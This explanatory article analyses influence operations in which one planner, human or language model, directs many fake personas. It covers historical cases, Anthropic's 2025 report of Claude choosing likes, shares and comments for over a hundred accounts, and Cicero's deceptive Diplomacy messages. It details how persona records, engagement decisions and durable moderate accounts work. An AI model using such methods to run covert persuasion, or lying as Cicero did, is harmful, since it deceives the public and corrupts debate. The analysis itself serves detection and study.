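# Influence operations in which one planner directs many AI-run personas

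## What it means for one planner to run many personas

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it, or hiding that its many voices have a single source. On social media, these operations often post from accounts with personas, which are invented identities that each have a biography, views and a style. Suppose a firm runs a hundred personas to win support for a toll bridge, and a local journalist posts that the bridge will cost more than its backers promised. The operation then needs a way to decide which accounts respond, whether each one comments, shares the post or likes someone else's reply, and how any comment is worded.

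The planner of an influence operation is the person, program or language model that decides what each persona does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation in which the planner was Anthropic's own model, Claude. It decided whether each of over a hundred accounts would like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines an influence operation as an effort to influence public or political debate and decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a somewhat broader definition, in which concealment is typical but not essential. Neither definition requires false content, so a hundred invented commuters who post only true things about a bridge are still an influence operation. Nimmo reserves the word "disinformation"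 for the deliberate spreading of false information, and some of the operations he discusses used genuine stolen documents.

### Five decisions

Running such an operation involves at least five decisions:

1. The objective: what the operation is for (here, getting the bridge approved).
2. The audience: whom it tries to reach (say, commuters in one suburb).
3. The account: which persona responds to a given post, and which ones do not.
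4. The action and its timing: a like, a share, a comment or nothing, now or later.
5. The wording of any text.

The planner usually chooses the account and the action together in an engagement decision, which determines whether a given account likes, shares, comments on or ignores a given post.

A model can make any combination of the five decisions. In several of the cases Anthropic described in 2026, Claude worked as a sub-editor or content writer in a production line that human editors already ran, so people made most of the decisions and Claude handled the wording. A model could also direct an operation without writing anything, for example by choosing which accounts give a thousand likes a day. A model is the planner when it picks the account and the action, whether or not it also writes the text, and operations of that kind are the subject here.

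Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social network that shows how finely a designer can divide the work. At each step an ordinary program selects which accounts get a turn. A language model then receives one account's persona, the posts that account can see and any private instructions, and proposes one action from a permitted list. Only if the action needs text does a second call to the model write it. Above the accounts sits a manager, also a model, which reads summaries of the campaign and sends out guidance but never posts. So "did AI run this campaign?" has no single answer even for a system that is open to inspection in every part. A model chose the actions and the words, and a schedule chose the accounts. (This is a simulation, and real operators may well divide the work differently.)

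The planner can also be a group of people together with a program they wrote. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) reports one such case, a wargame in which each team backed one of two candidates on a made-up social network, ran one account by hand and could script up to 40 bots.

### Three arrangements

When a model chooses the accounts and the actions, its choices depend heavily on how much information it has. A smaller example has four accounts instead of a hundred: a retired bus driver who complained last month about the detour around the river, a nurse who argued with the journalist yesterday, a shopkeeper who has praised the bridge twice this week, and a student who mostly posts about music. The journalist then publishes the post about costs.

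With a central planner, one model reads all four records together with the post. It might have the bus driver comment about the detour, have the nurse like his comment, and leave the other two out. In that case, the planner chooses to keep the shopkeeper silent because of what the bus driver is doing. Central coordination means that one planner decides what each persona does and can take all the others into account.

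With isolated calls, the operator's software sends the model the post and one persona at a time, and asks what this person would do. No call includes the records of the other three personas. Each answer may make sense for its persona, but nobody has chosen how many accounts comment in total. Suppose each call independently results in a comment one time in four. On average one account comments, which may be what the firm wants, but exactly one comments in only 42% of cases. None comment in 32% (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and two or more do in the remaining 26%. Adding accounts does not solve this, because a hundred accounts that each comment one time in a hundred give a split within a few points of this one. In practice the calls would probably not be independent, because the same model judges the same post each time, which makes the accounts more likely to comment together or all stay away.

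Isolated personas can still see each other's earlier comments. If the nurse's turn comes after the bus driver's, his comment is already in the thread, and the model may have her like it just because she favours the bridge. Some coordination can happen this way without any planner arranging it.

In a group of agents, each persona has its own model process, and these processes exchange messages. The bus driver's agent offers to answer, the nurse's agent offers support, and the other two stay out of the thread. To an outside reader, the thread looks exactly as it did under the central planner. But each agent's information about the others' plans is limited to the messages they send it, so two agents may claim the same post, or each may wait for another to take it.

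*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the "coordination tax", which arises because several agents must compress into messages what one agent would hold in a single memory. The paper compares arrangements of agents on ordinary tasks such as financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Errors grew 17.2-fold in systems whose agents worked independently and 4.4-fold in systems with a central coordinator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. Central coordination did not help on every task. Agents that exchanged messages as peers did 9.2% better than a single agent at web navigation, and on sequential planning every design with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than one agent alone. None of these tasks involved influencing anyone, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a campaign would go. The paper's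 definitions are easier to apply to influence operations. Under them, a central planner with a hundred personas is a single agent, because all the reasoning happens in one loop.

Real systems may mix the arrangements. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) includes a setting that combines a committee with a central planner: each agent proposes strategies, and a separate orchestrator merges them into one ranked list. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that adapt locally and synchronise with a central node from time to time, and notes that this makes command harder to distinguish from emergent behaviour.

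Different arrangements can produce the same thread, so the accounts alone may not show what decided their behaviour. Anthropic points out that a social media site usually sees an operation once its content is circulating, while the model's developer may see it while its operators are still building it. The developer can no longer see the operation once it is live. Evidence of who planned an operation therefore tends to come from a different source than evidence of whom it reached, and good evidence of both is rare.

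### One model, many stored records

Many AI-run personas usually share one model, which software calls again and again, each time with a different stored record. The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's full account of the 2025 operation, reports that the operators kept their personas in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and that this gave each persona continuity across platforms. In the main simulations by Olejnik and colleagues, one model, Gemma 4 31B, ran all 1,000 operator accounts and all 10,000 simulated members of the public.

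Between calls, a persona is a file. Moving from isolated calls to a central planner can take little engineering, since the difference is whether the software puts one persona's record into the call or all of them. A hundred long histories may be too much to include in full, in which case the planner has to work from summaries, as the manager in *IO Factory* does. Central planners therefore vary in how much information they have about their personas.

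Sharing instructions is different from sharing a planner. Anthropic's 2026 report describes operations in which operators reused text files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, along with shared lists of approved sources and banned words. The people who used this material to produce content didn't need to coordinate or even know one another. Such files can set everyone's aims and wording, but they don't determine which account should reply to a particular journalist.

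A large number of AI accounts also does not imply that there is a planner. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and matched agents there to 106,916 accounts on X. It found that 99.99% of those accounts controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no coordinated operators running several agents each. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because one person can open several X accounts, and most of these accounts had no followers and a default picture. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the agents had separate owners.

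### What coordination could add

An operation with many personas is well suited to astroturfing, which means making a sponsored message look like spontaneous opinion from ordinary people. Nimmo describes a case from 2017 in which astroturfed Twitter accounts accused Polish protesters of astroturfing. The accounts posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, and their activity fell back to zero within a couple of hours.

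Some firms run influence operations for paying clients, a business known as influence-as-a-service. The client gets deniability and does not have to build the capability itself. The firm keeps the same accounts and software and changes the objective for each client. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French advertising agency that supported different political sides depending on who was paying.

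The benefit of central coordination to such a client is less obvious than it looks. The natural comparison is with one persuasive chatbot. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that language models would make personalised content cheaper and make real-time, one-on-one conversations possible. A chatbot like this succeeds or fails by what it tells one person. Running a thousand copies allows a thousand such conversations, but needs no coordination beyond a list of people to talk to.

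A reader who meets several personas in the same thread may take them for people who reached their views separately, and give their agreement more weight than it deserves. Schroeder and colleagues' argument that many coordinated voices can do more than isolated messages depends on readers making this mistake, called false independence. But separate model calls with no planner can also fill a thread with agreeing voices. Apart from the quality of the arguments and the number of voices, the planner's own contribution is the effect of choosing who speaks, who keeps quiet, and what to do next in light of how people react. This coordination might add a lot to what one persuasive chatbot can do, or it might mostly save the operator labour. It adds nothing where no real person reads the thread, and Anthropic reports that most of the content it found in its 2026 cases drew little or no authentic engagement.

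### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation got. Nimmo devised it while he was head of investigations at Graphika, a social media analytics company. The scale has six categories, and the examples are Nimmo's.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Iran's early attempts on Facebook to interfere in the 2012 Republican primaries |
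| Two | Beyond the first community on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting point | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media | A fake Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
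| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

The category describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. It also measures spread, not effect. Nimmo argues that outsiders watching a live operation cannot measure changes in opinion, but can track whether its content reached new communities, which it must do before it can change minds there. Spread and effect can differ widely. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring firearms. That put it in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the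 other.

The scale is also weak for operations with many personas because it suits campaigns meant to go viral, while a planner may instead use its personas to get to know people in one community and stay there. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and quotes Anthropic's 2025 call for measures built around relationships and community integration. Such an operation could have some effect without ever leaving Category One or Two, but a failed one could also stay there, so the category alone doesn't show whether the operation worked.

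## Before 2025: account-scheduling software and the people who directed it

Before 2025, the software behind fake accounts mostly stored personas, logged them in and carried out actions in bulk, while people decided each campaign's purpose and audience. From about 2022, operators also used text generators for much of the writing. None of the well-documented cases from this period shows a language model choosing which account should engage with a given post, as Claude did in the operation of spring 2025. In some cases, though, nobody outside the operation knows who or what made that choice.

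### AIMS

By 2017 an Israeli group was offering clients software that created fake accounts and let one person switch easily between them. Journalists call the group Team Jorge, after the alias of its head, Tal Hanan, who denies any wrongdoing. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes how reporters posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to delay an election. Between July and December 2022 they watched demonstrations of the group's newer platform, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), which held more than 30,000 profiles with accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon.

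In one demonstration, Hanan typed four keywords, "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby", and asked for ten negative tweets, which appeared twelve seconds later. One attacked the "nepotism of president of Chad brother Déby", a phrase that does little more than string the keywords together. A person chose the subject, the side and the number of tweets, and the software supplied the wording. Hanan described the software as artificial intelligence, but the published accounts don't identify the model.

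One of Hanan's associates told the reporters that a single operator could hold 300 profiles and spread a message across a country in two hours. At that rate about a hundred people could have run the whole catalogue. Two hours divided among 300 profiles is 24 seconds each, which leaves little time to read a thread and choose a suitable persona for it, so operators presumably handled accounts in batches. (This was a sales pitch. Hanan also claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns and won 27 of them, which nobody has confirmed.)

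The accounts did exist, and at the reporters' request Hanan's network used them to spread a false rumour that an emu famous on the internet had died. The Guardian (2023) and its partners traced about 2,000 linked bots on Facebook and Twitter, starting from accounts that Team Jorge had shown in its presentations. The bots had taken part in campaigns in about 20 countries, mostly over what looked like commercial disputes.

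One British campaign gives an idea of how the accounts worked together. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's information laws, ruled that the government should name companies that had won pandemic contracts through a fast lane for the politically connected. A persona called Canaelan, who had tweeted about basketball and the price of a KitKat, complained that the ruling was political. Other personas replied, some outraged and some merely puzzled, but all against the ruling. Readers could easily have mistaken the personas for independent people who happened to agree, but creating that impression required only a shared target and a shared opinion. Nothing in the thread suggests that the operators gave different personas different jobs.

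### Meliorator

Meliorator, a Russian system, gave its personas different jobs. *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory the FBI wrote with the US Cyber National Mission Force and agencies in the Netherlands and Canada, describes the system's parts. Operators worked in a control panel called Brigadir, and a program behind it called Taras created and ran the personas.

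The panel had one tab for "souls" and another for "thoughts". A soul was an identity. The operator chose some of its characteristics, or an archetype that grouped it with personas of similar politics, and the software filled in the rest: a location, political views, a biography. The software saved the soul in a database and registered an account for it on X. A thought was a stored action or sequence of actions, such as liking, sharing or reposting something, or commenting with a video or link. An operator could attach a thought to one soul or to a whole group.

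An operator who wanted fifty conservative American personas to share a video could set that up as a single job in the panel, without having to log in to each account or consider whether each persona had a good reason to share it.

Each persona also had one of three roles, which it kept for life:

- Accounts with full profiles, including a photo and a political biography, posted the most.
- Nearly empty accounts mainly liked what others had shared.
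- Accounts that the software built from data collected on the web gathered followers, looked the most genuine and amplified messages from both bots and real users.

This is a division of labour controlled by one system, but the designers set it in advance. Meliorator could have one persona repeat another's message, which a fixed rule can do. Nothing in the advisory suggests that it could keep one persona quiet because of what another was doing, as a central planner can.

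It is harder to tell whether people or the software wrote the messages. According to the advisory, the software could formulate messages, including their topic and framing, to suit a persona's archetype. The advisory calls the whole package AI-enhanced but doesn't name a language model. Much of the content needed little writing. In one example from the US Justice Department, a supposed Minneapolis resident posted a video of Vladimir Putin calling parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania gifts from the Soviet forces. Another persona replied to a federal candidate's posts about Ukraine with a Putin video.

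Meliorator could manage hundreds of identities and answer direct messages, but it generally avoided conversations because they require replies in real time. In this respect it was almost the opposite of a persuasive chatbot.

People set the bot farm's objectives. According to the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, organised the development of the software in 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members had access to the bot farm. In July 2024 the department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains that the operators had used to register accounts. X suspended the accounts that were still active, having already removed a significant number. Neither the department nor the advisory reports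 how many real people engaged with the accounts.

### Two botnets with language models

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and within months a botnet on Twitter was using it. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe finding the network by searching for a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others kept linking to the same three sham news sites. Yang and Menczer then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to those sites and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. It mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was closer to spam than to political campaigning.

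ChatGPT wrote tweets and replies for fox8. Yang and Menczer conclude that other behaviour followed "pre-established rules", and suspect that a single probabilistic model set how often the accounts posted, replied and retweeted. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. In the simplest such model, the software would choose each account's next action at random, with fixed probabilities, regardless of what the other accounts were doing.

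The simplest version of the single model, in which every account drew from the same fixed mix of tweet types, doesn't fit the data well. Under that version, an account with 150 tweets would have a share of original tweets within about 7 percentage points of the average 19 times in 20. The actual standard deviation across accounts was 22 points. Accounts with very few tweets would explain part of the spread, but the rules probably also differed between accounts or changed over time. Yang and Menczer present the single model as speculation, and outsiders can't recover the rules from the tweets.

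The network's bots coordinated in one simple way, by following and replying to one another to look popular. Each bot followed about 13 others on average, and any two were roughly 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of accounts that had discussed AI. Coordinating this way would require only a list of the network's accounts.

In 2024 Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub found a political network that used language models more systematically. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times, always in reply to real users. The personas were American conservatives who supported Donald Trump for president, attacked four Democratic senators, and took sides in two Republican primaries. Between political replies they commented on sport, probably to look like ordinary users.

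The model wrote replies to fit the posts above them. The operator first used an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Fragments of instructions that leaked into the posts show that the operator told the model which side to take and what to leave out. The fragments read like instructions for one reply at a time, which would make this a case of isolated calls, but they can't show everything the software did.

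It is much less clear how the network chose the posts. Collier reported for NBC News, in *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, that nobody outside the network knew exactly how it automated its posting. A search for politicians' names, with a rule for dividing up the results, would have been enough. The choice of campaigns looks more like the work of a person who changed the list over time. Attacks on Senators Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown came in short bursts in May and June, starting with one about a World Health Organization treaty, while attacks on Senator Tammy Baldwin ran for most of the year.

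The accounts sometimes attacked the same target together, and they could be a nuisance. The campaign of Abraham Hamadeh, a Republican candidate for Congress in Arizona, told Collier that it noticed a wave of critical replies whenever he posted. Isolated calls working from the same list would explain this as well as a plan to surround him would.

There is little sign that the network changed anything. By mid-September 2024 it had received 3,131 likes, or about one for every 40 posts, and 2,453 reposts. Both candidates it backed in Republican primaries lost. In Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), Linvill doubted that posts like these would sway many voters on their own. But more people may have seen the posts than the likes suggest. A typical post had several dozen views, which comes to a few million across the network, though many of those views may have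 come from the same users or other bots.

These accounts also never answered anyone who replied to them. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to yard signs, which people see in passing and which can make a candidate look popular. Such posts can exploit false independence, but they lack the main strength of a persuasive chatbot, the ability to respond to an objection.

### What OpenAI found in May 2024

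The botnets were discovered because their operators failed to filter out refusals and stray instructions, but a model's developer can see more than these mistakes. Nimmo, who had devised the Breakout Scale, wrote OpenAI's first report on the subject, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). It covers five operations that the company had disrupted over three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one by STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel.

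All five used OpenAI's models to produce content, which they mixed with material from elsewhere, such as old memes and posts that people had written by hand. The operators also used the models to fix code, translate, proofread, and invent names and biographies for accounts. OpenAI's summary, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), reports that the models let operators produce more text with fewer language errors than they could have managed alone. It does not describe a model deciding which accounts should act.

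Several operations did stage conversations among their own accounts:

- Spamouflage, the Chinese network, had one account on X criticise the dissident Cai Xia and others reply. All ten comments under the post came from the network, and OpenAI saw no real account join in.
- A Russian network that OpenAI named Bad Grammar ran at least a dozen accounts on Telegram. It sometimes had two personas comment on the same post from opposite sides, perhaps to sharpen a quarrel or to appeal to two audiences.
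- Doppelganger, the other Russian operation, posted memes on the site 9GAG and had three to five accounts answer with "hahaha" or "lol". Real users often called them bots.

Coordination can hurt an operation, as it did in the last case. The accounts were mostly created on the same day and reacted only to Doppelganger's content, so putting them together in one thread made them easier to recognise.

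In STOIC's operation, nobody matched the comment to the post. One account replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music by complaining that Qatar was buying up America. Sometimes two accounts with the same profile picture replied in the same thread. A planner that read the post and both accounts' records could probably have avoided these mistakes, but so could a careful employee, and a simple check could probably have caught the duplicate pictures.

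None of the five operations rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and Bad Grammar stayed in Category One. OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audiences from using its models. It could report only on operations it caught using its services, so a more successful one may have escaped notice. Still, its findings agree with Clemson's. Language models helped operators produce more posts, but the operators continued to struggle to get real people to respond. In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported uses ranging from simple requests for content to "multi-stage efforts to analyze and reply to social media posts". Models were by then processing more of the conversation, but this fell short of deciding which accounts should take part in it.

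The table sets out who or what made each of the five decisions, as far as the public evidence goes.

| System | Objective and audience | Account | Action and timing | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Clients and operators | Operators, probably in batches | Operators and software, in unknown proportions | Text generator, from an operator's keywords |
| Meliorator | RT staff and an FSB officer | Operators, for one persona or a group | Stored actions and fixed roles | Partly automated, by archetype |
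| fox8 | Its operator | Probably fixed rules | Probably fixed rules with an element of chance | ChatGPT, for at least some tweets and replies |
| Clemson network | Its operator | Unknown | Always a reply; timing unknown | An OpenAI model, then Dolphin |
| OpenAI's five cases | Operators | Operators or their scripts, as far as is known | Operators or their scripts, as far as is known | Models for some texts, people for others |

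### Cicero

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a system that ran several conversations at once from a single plan, which none of these operations is known to have done. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. In every round the players negotiate in private, two at a time, then secretly write orders that all take effect together. A player can rarely get far without allies, and no promise is binding.

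*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero as a dialogue system joined to strategic reasoning. The two parts worked in a loop:

1. Cicero predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning module looked for good moves against those predictions, and adjusted the predictions on the assumption that the others were also looking for good moves.
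3. For each conversation, the module set an intent, which consisted of the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it wanted from that partner.
4. A language model wrote a message to fit the intent, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would damage the plan.

When an answer arrived, Cicero repeated the loop. Suppose it is playing France and plans to take Belgium. It asks Germany to support the attack and promises England that the French fleet will stay out of the Channel. Both messages come from one plan, so Cicero doesn't promise England one position for the fleet while telling Germany to expect another. If Germany refuses, Cicero changes the plan and can adjust its next message to England to match.

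Of the five decisions, the rules of the game set the objective and the audience, and Cicero had only one account. Its planning module chose the actions, and its language model wrote the messages. The planner coordinated the conversations centrally, although it was a search procedure rather than a language model.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. In one game, it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

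A player can win at Diplomacy through better tactics, with messages that merely avoid giving offence, so winning doesn't show how persuasive the messages were. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) accepts that Cicero was strong at strategy and wrote like a person, but treats its skill at persuasion as a separate question. To answer it, a researcher has to connect what one player asked for with what the other then did, and allow for moves the other player would have made anyway. The same difficulty arises with a social media campaign, where the responses are opinions and mostly invisible.

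Critics have also questioned how honest the messages were. Cicero kept revising its plan, so a promise could match the plan when it was made but not by the time orders were due. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that this doesn't explain every false message. In one game, Cicero, playing as France, made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In another, it was offline for ten minutes and explained its absence to a human player with a story about a girlfriend. That lie had nothing to do with any move on the board. The language model seems to have made it up to sound human, which suggests that a planner can set a conversation's purpose without controlling everything said in it.

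Some of Cicero's design carries over to influence operations. A planner could give each persona an aim for each conversation, have a language model write to that aim, and revise the aims as people respond. But several features of Diplomacy made planning much easier than it would be in a campaign to sway public opinion.

After each round of Diplomacy, Cicero could count its territories and see whether Germany had done as it promised. An influence operation can count likes and replies, but someone who likes a comment in favor of a bridge may have supported the bridge already. A planner that learns from likes could therefore become very good at getting them from people who already agree.

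The game also has a fixed list of legal moves and exactly seven players, all of whom need to negotiate. A program can therefore compare plans by working out how the other players might respond, and can practise over many simulated games. A planner on social media doesn't know who is reading, and most readers have no reason to answer a stranger and can easily ignore one, as the Clemson network's 130,000 replies suggest.

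The gap is narrower when an operation's goal is specific and observable. If the toll-bridge firm wants forty named councillors to vote yes, it knows its audience and can count the votes at the end, and many of the councillors will talk to people who contact them. It has none of these advantages if it wants to change what a city thinks about tolls.

Cicero is evidence that one planner can keep many conversations consistent, but it doesn't show whether several voices from one source persuade people better than one does. Everyone who negotiated with Cicero knew they were dealing with a single player, such as France or Austria, that had its own interests, so it could not pose as several independent people.

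## Spring 2025: the operation in which Claude chose which accounts would engage

On 23 April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned an operator who was using Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook. Language models had been writing posts for such accounts for about two years, but Claude also chose which accounts would engage, which was new. With Meliorator, operators had instead attached stored actions to the personas.

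Anthropic concluded that the operator was selling influence-as-a-service to clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Three of its researchers, Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, wrote the full report, *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*. The Hacker News, which quotes from their account, reports at least four campaigns and describes these themes:

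- The United Arab Emirates is a better place to do business than Europe, with its heavy regulation.
- Europe should worry about its energy security.
- Iranian audiences saw material about cultural identity.
- Certain Albanian figures deserve support, and opposition figures in an unnamed European country do not.
- Kenya's development projects, and some of its politicians, deserve support.

That makes five themes for at least four campaigns, so one campaign may have covered two of them. One client may also have bought more than one campaign.

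The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. If the total was 20,000, that is about 200 per persona. The total measures the personas' activity, not how many people replied or changed their minds, and it probably includes people who got a single like from a stranger and never noticed.

### From a stored record to a comment

Anthropic lists Claude's tasks without setting out their order, but most of them depend on the result of another, so the cycle probably went roughly like this:

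1. The operators' software retrieved a persona's record, a JSON file that held the persona's attributes, the themes it was meant to promote and its past engagement.
2. The software gave Claude information from the record, together with a post by a real user and the client's political objective.
3. Claude chose to like, share, comment on or ignore the post.
4. If the choice was to comment, Claude wrote the text in the persona's voice and native language.
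5. If the persona needed a picture, Claude wrote a prompt for one of two image-generation tools and evaluated what the tool produced.
6. The software added the new activity to the record.

JSON suits persona records because it divides each one into labelled fields. A program can add a comment to a persona's history without changing the biography, and can quickly do the same for a hundred personas.

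Suppose the toll-bridge firm has hired a service like this one, and the river is in Wales. A resident posts a photo of a heron and writes that the detour at least gave her time to take the picture. The software sends the post to Claude to decide whether each of three personas should engage with it. The personas all support the bridge but otherwise have different politics.

| Persona | What the record contains | Decision | Text | Change to the record |
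|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | Teacher on the centre-left; writes in Welsh; wants better buses | Comment | In Welsh: a lovely bird, though she would sooner see it from a bridge than from a traffic queue | The comment and the resident's name |
| Tom | Green voter; cycles to work; often posts about river wildlife | Like | None | The like and the resident's name |
| Gareth | Conservative builder; posts about council tax and rugby | Ignore | None | None, or a note that he skipped the post |

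Only Nia mentions the bridge, and only in passing. Tom's like makes his name slightly familiar to the resident, though it does nothing directly for the bridge. If she posts about the detour again next week, Nia's and Tom's records will both show that they have interacted with her before, and Nia can refer back to the heron. A few days later, Nia might also post a picture of the river. Claude would describe the picture, a separate tool would make it, and Claude would reject it if it didn't fit the area, for example if it showed palm trees on the banks.

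Gareth's silence is also the model's decision. A model that can choose to ignore a post can avoid mismatched replies like those in STOIC's operation, if it has enough information about the persona to recognise them.

### Moderate views and long-lived accounts

None of the operation's content went viral. Anthropic concludes that the operators wanted accounts that would last, take moderate political positions and keep engaging people, rather than posts that would go viral. It doesn't give the operators' reasons.

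The first is that the stored records gain value with age. A persona that has chatted with 200 people over several months has acquaintances and a past that the operators can't quickly replace. A viral post might win a large audience for a day, but it also attracts journalists and the platform's investigators. If the platform then removes the account, the operators lose both, and a firm with several clients loses a persona it could have used for other work.

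Moderate views suit the same business, because a persona who thinks the Emirates are a sensible place to open an office can talk to people of most political views without starting an argument, and other users have little reason to report it. The themes, such as European regulatory frameworks, were also rather dull and unlikely to anger many people. Claude might also have refused to write more extreme material, though Anthropic's post doesn't mention any refusals.

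According to The Hacker News, the operators also instructed the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots. This suggests the operators planned to keep the accounts for some time, since short-lived accounts have little need for such replies. The accounts could therefore respond to a challenge, which the Clemson network never did.

Operators in a separate case explicitly stated similar aims, so the preference for durable accounts isn't limited to the users of one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group that wanted a lasting presence on American social media platforms. One of the group's documents, about Facebook, recommended personas with believable daily lives. They would start with lifestyle content and professional commentary, and later amplify the group's narratives by interacting with one another.

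Another possible explanation for the lack of viral posts is that the operators couldn't produce any. A firm in that position would have good reason to tell its clients that it was pursuing a long-term strategy. Anthropic had access to the operators' requests, so its judgement about their strategy is better informed than an outsider's would be. But its post doesn't quote an instruction to avoid viral content, and the result would look much the same if the operators had tried to go viral and failed.

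### Whether "orchestrator" meant a central planner

Anthropic calls Claude an "orchestrator" of the accounts. The word suggests a central planner, but it would also fit a model that handled the accounts through isolated calls.

Readers at the time understood it in both ways. The newsletter asimovaddendum (2025), in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, compared Claude to "a project manager of sorts", which implies that it had the whole team in view. SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025) tried to guess what the operators had typed, since Anthropic hadn't published it, and its guess at the engagement request concerned a single account. (The guess is evidence of how a security specialist read the report, not of what the operators did.)

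The best evidence for a central planner is a sentence about record-keeping. Lebedev, Moix and Klein, quoted in The Hacker News, write that the framework let operators track and update personas' attributes, history and themes "across multiple accounts simultaneously". An ordinary database can update many records at once without any model comparing them.

Other wording weakly suggests instead that Claude decided for each account separately. Like, share, comment and ignore are the options one account has when responding to one post. A planner that weighed all the accounts together would more naturally produce a list of which account does what. Anthropic also describes the decisions as depending on the personas and the clients' objectives, and gives no example of Claude holding one account back because of another.

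The full report includes a diagram of the operation's architecture, which Abidi reproduces in *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. A diagram could settle whether Claude decided for each persona separately only if it showed how many persona records went into each call. Abidi, The Hacker News, the quoted passages and Anthropic's own post don't give that number. The quoted wording makes separate decisions seem somewhat more likely, but the public evidence fits both arrangements.

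The accounts' visible behaviour wouldn't show whether the operation used a central planner or separate calls, either. In the heron example, both could produce the same comment, like and silence, because Gareth has no interest in herons whatever Nia does. To tell the difference, someone would have to delete Nia and run the post again. If Gareth now comments, his earlier silence depended on her.

In an intermediate arrangement, the software could handle each account in a separate call but include a shared log in every call. When Gareth's turn came, the log would include Nia's earlier comment, so Claude could avoid a pile-up without planning in advance. The operation kept engagement histories for all its accounts, so this would have taken little extra work, but nothing public shows that the operators did it.

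With a list of the accounts, outsiders could at least look for signs of planning. Suppose 25 personas work for one client, and each engages with one post in ten. A post then attracts 2.5 of them on average, and the three cases differ in how much that number varies:

- If the decisions are independent, the standard deviation is 1.5.
- If a planner sends either two or three accounts to every post, it is 0.5.
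- If separate calls tend to favour the same posts, it is higher. Say that half the posts interest nobody and the other half draw each persona one time in five. The standard deviation is then almost 2.9.

Unusually even numbers would suggest that something was coordinating the accounts, though it might only be a program that stops after the third. Outsiders can't run this test because, as SecurityBreak points out, Anthropic published screenshots and some content but didn't identify the social media accounts.

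It is also unclear who chose the posts. Before Claude could decide anything, a person or a program had to find a post and pick the personas to consider for it. If the software offered each post to just one persona, the software chose the account, and Claude chose only whether and how that account would engage. If it offered each post to every persona working for that client, Claude had much more influence over which accounts engaged.

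Of the five decisions, the clients and operators set the objective and presumably the audience. Claude chose the action, wrote the text, and at least helped choose the account. Anthropic says users in such cases orchestrate systems "semi-autonomously", which seems fair.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), a study of small models that came out four months later, uses a similar term, "semi-autonomous", for a stage it describes as near-term, in which people still decide whom to engage and with what tactics. Claude was already making some of those decisions in the spring. The paper's fully autonomous stage requires a system that continually improves its own narratives and tactics according to what works. Updating a record after each comment doesn't meet that requirement, because the record could grow without the strategy changing. Anthropic doesn't report that Claude revised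 the campaigns based on their results.
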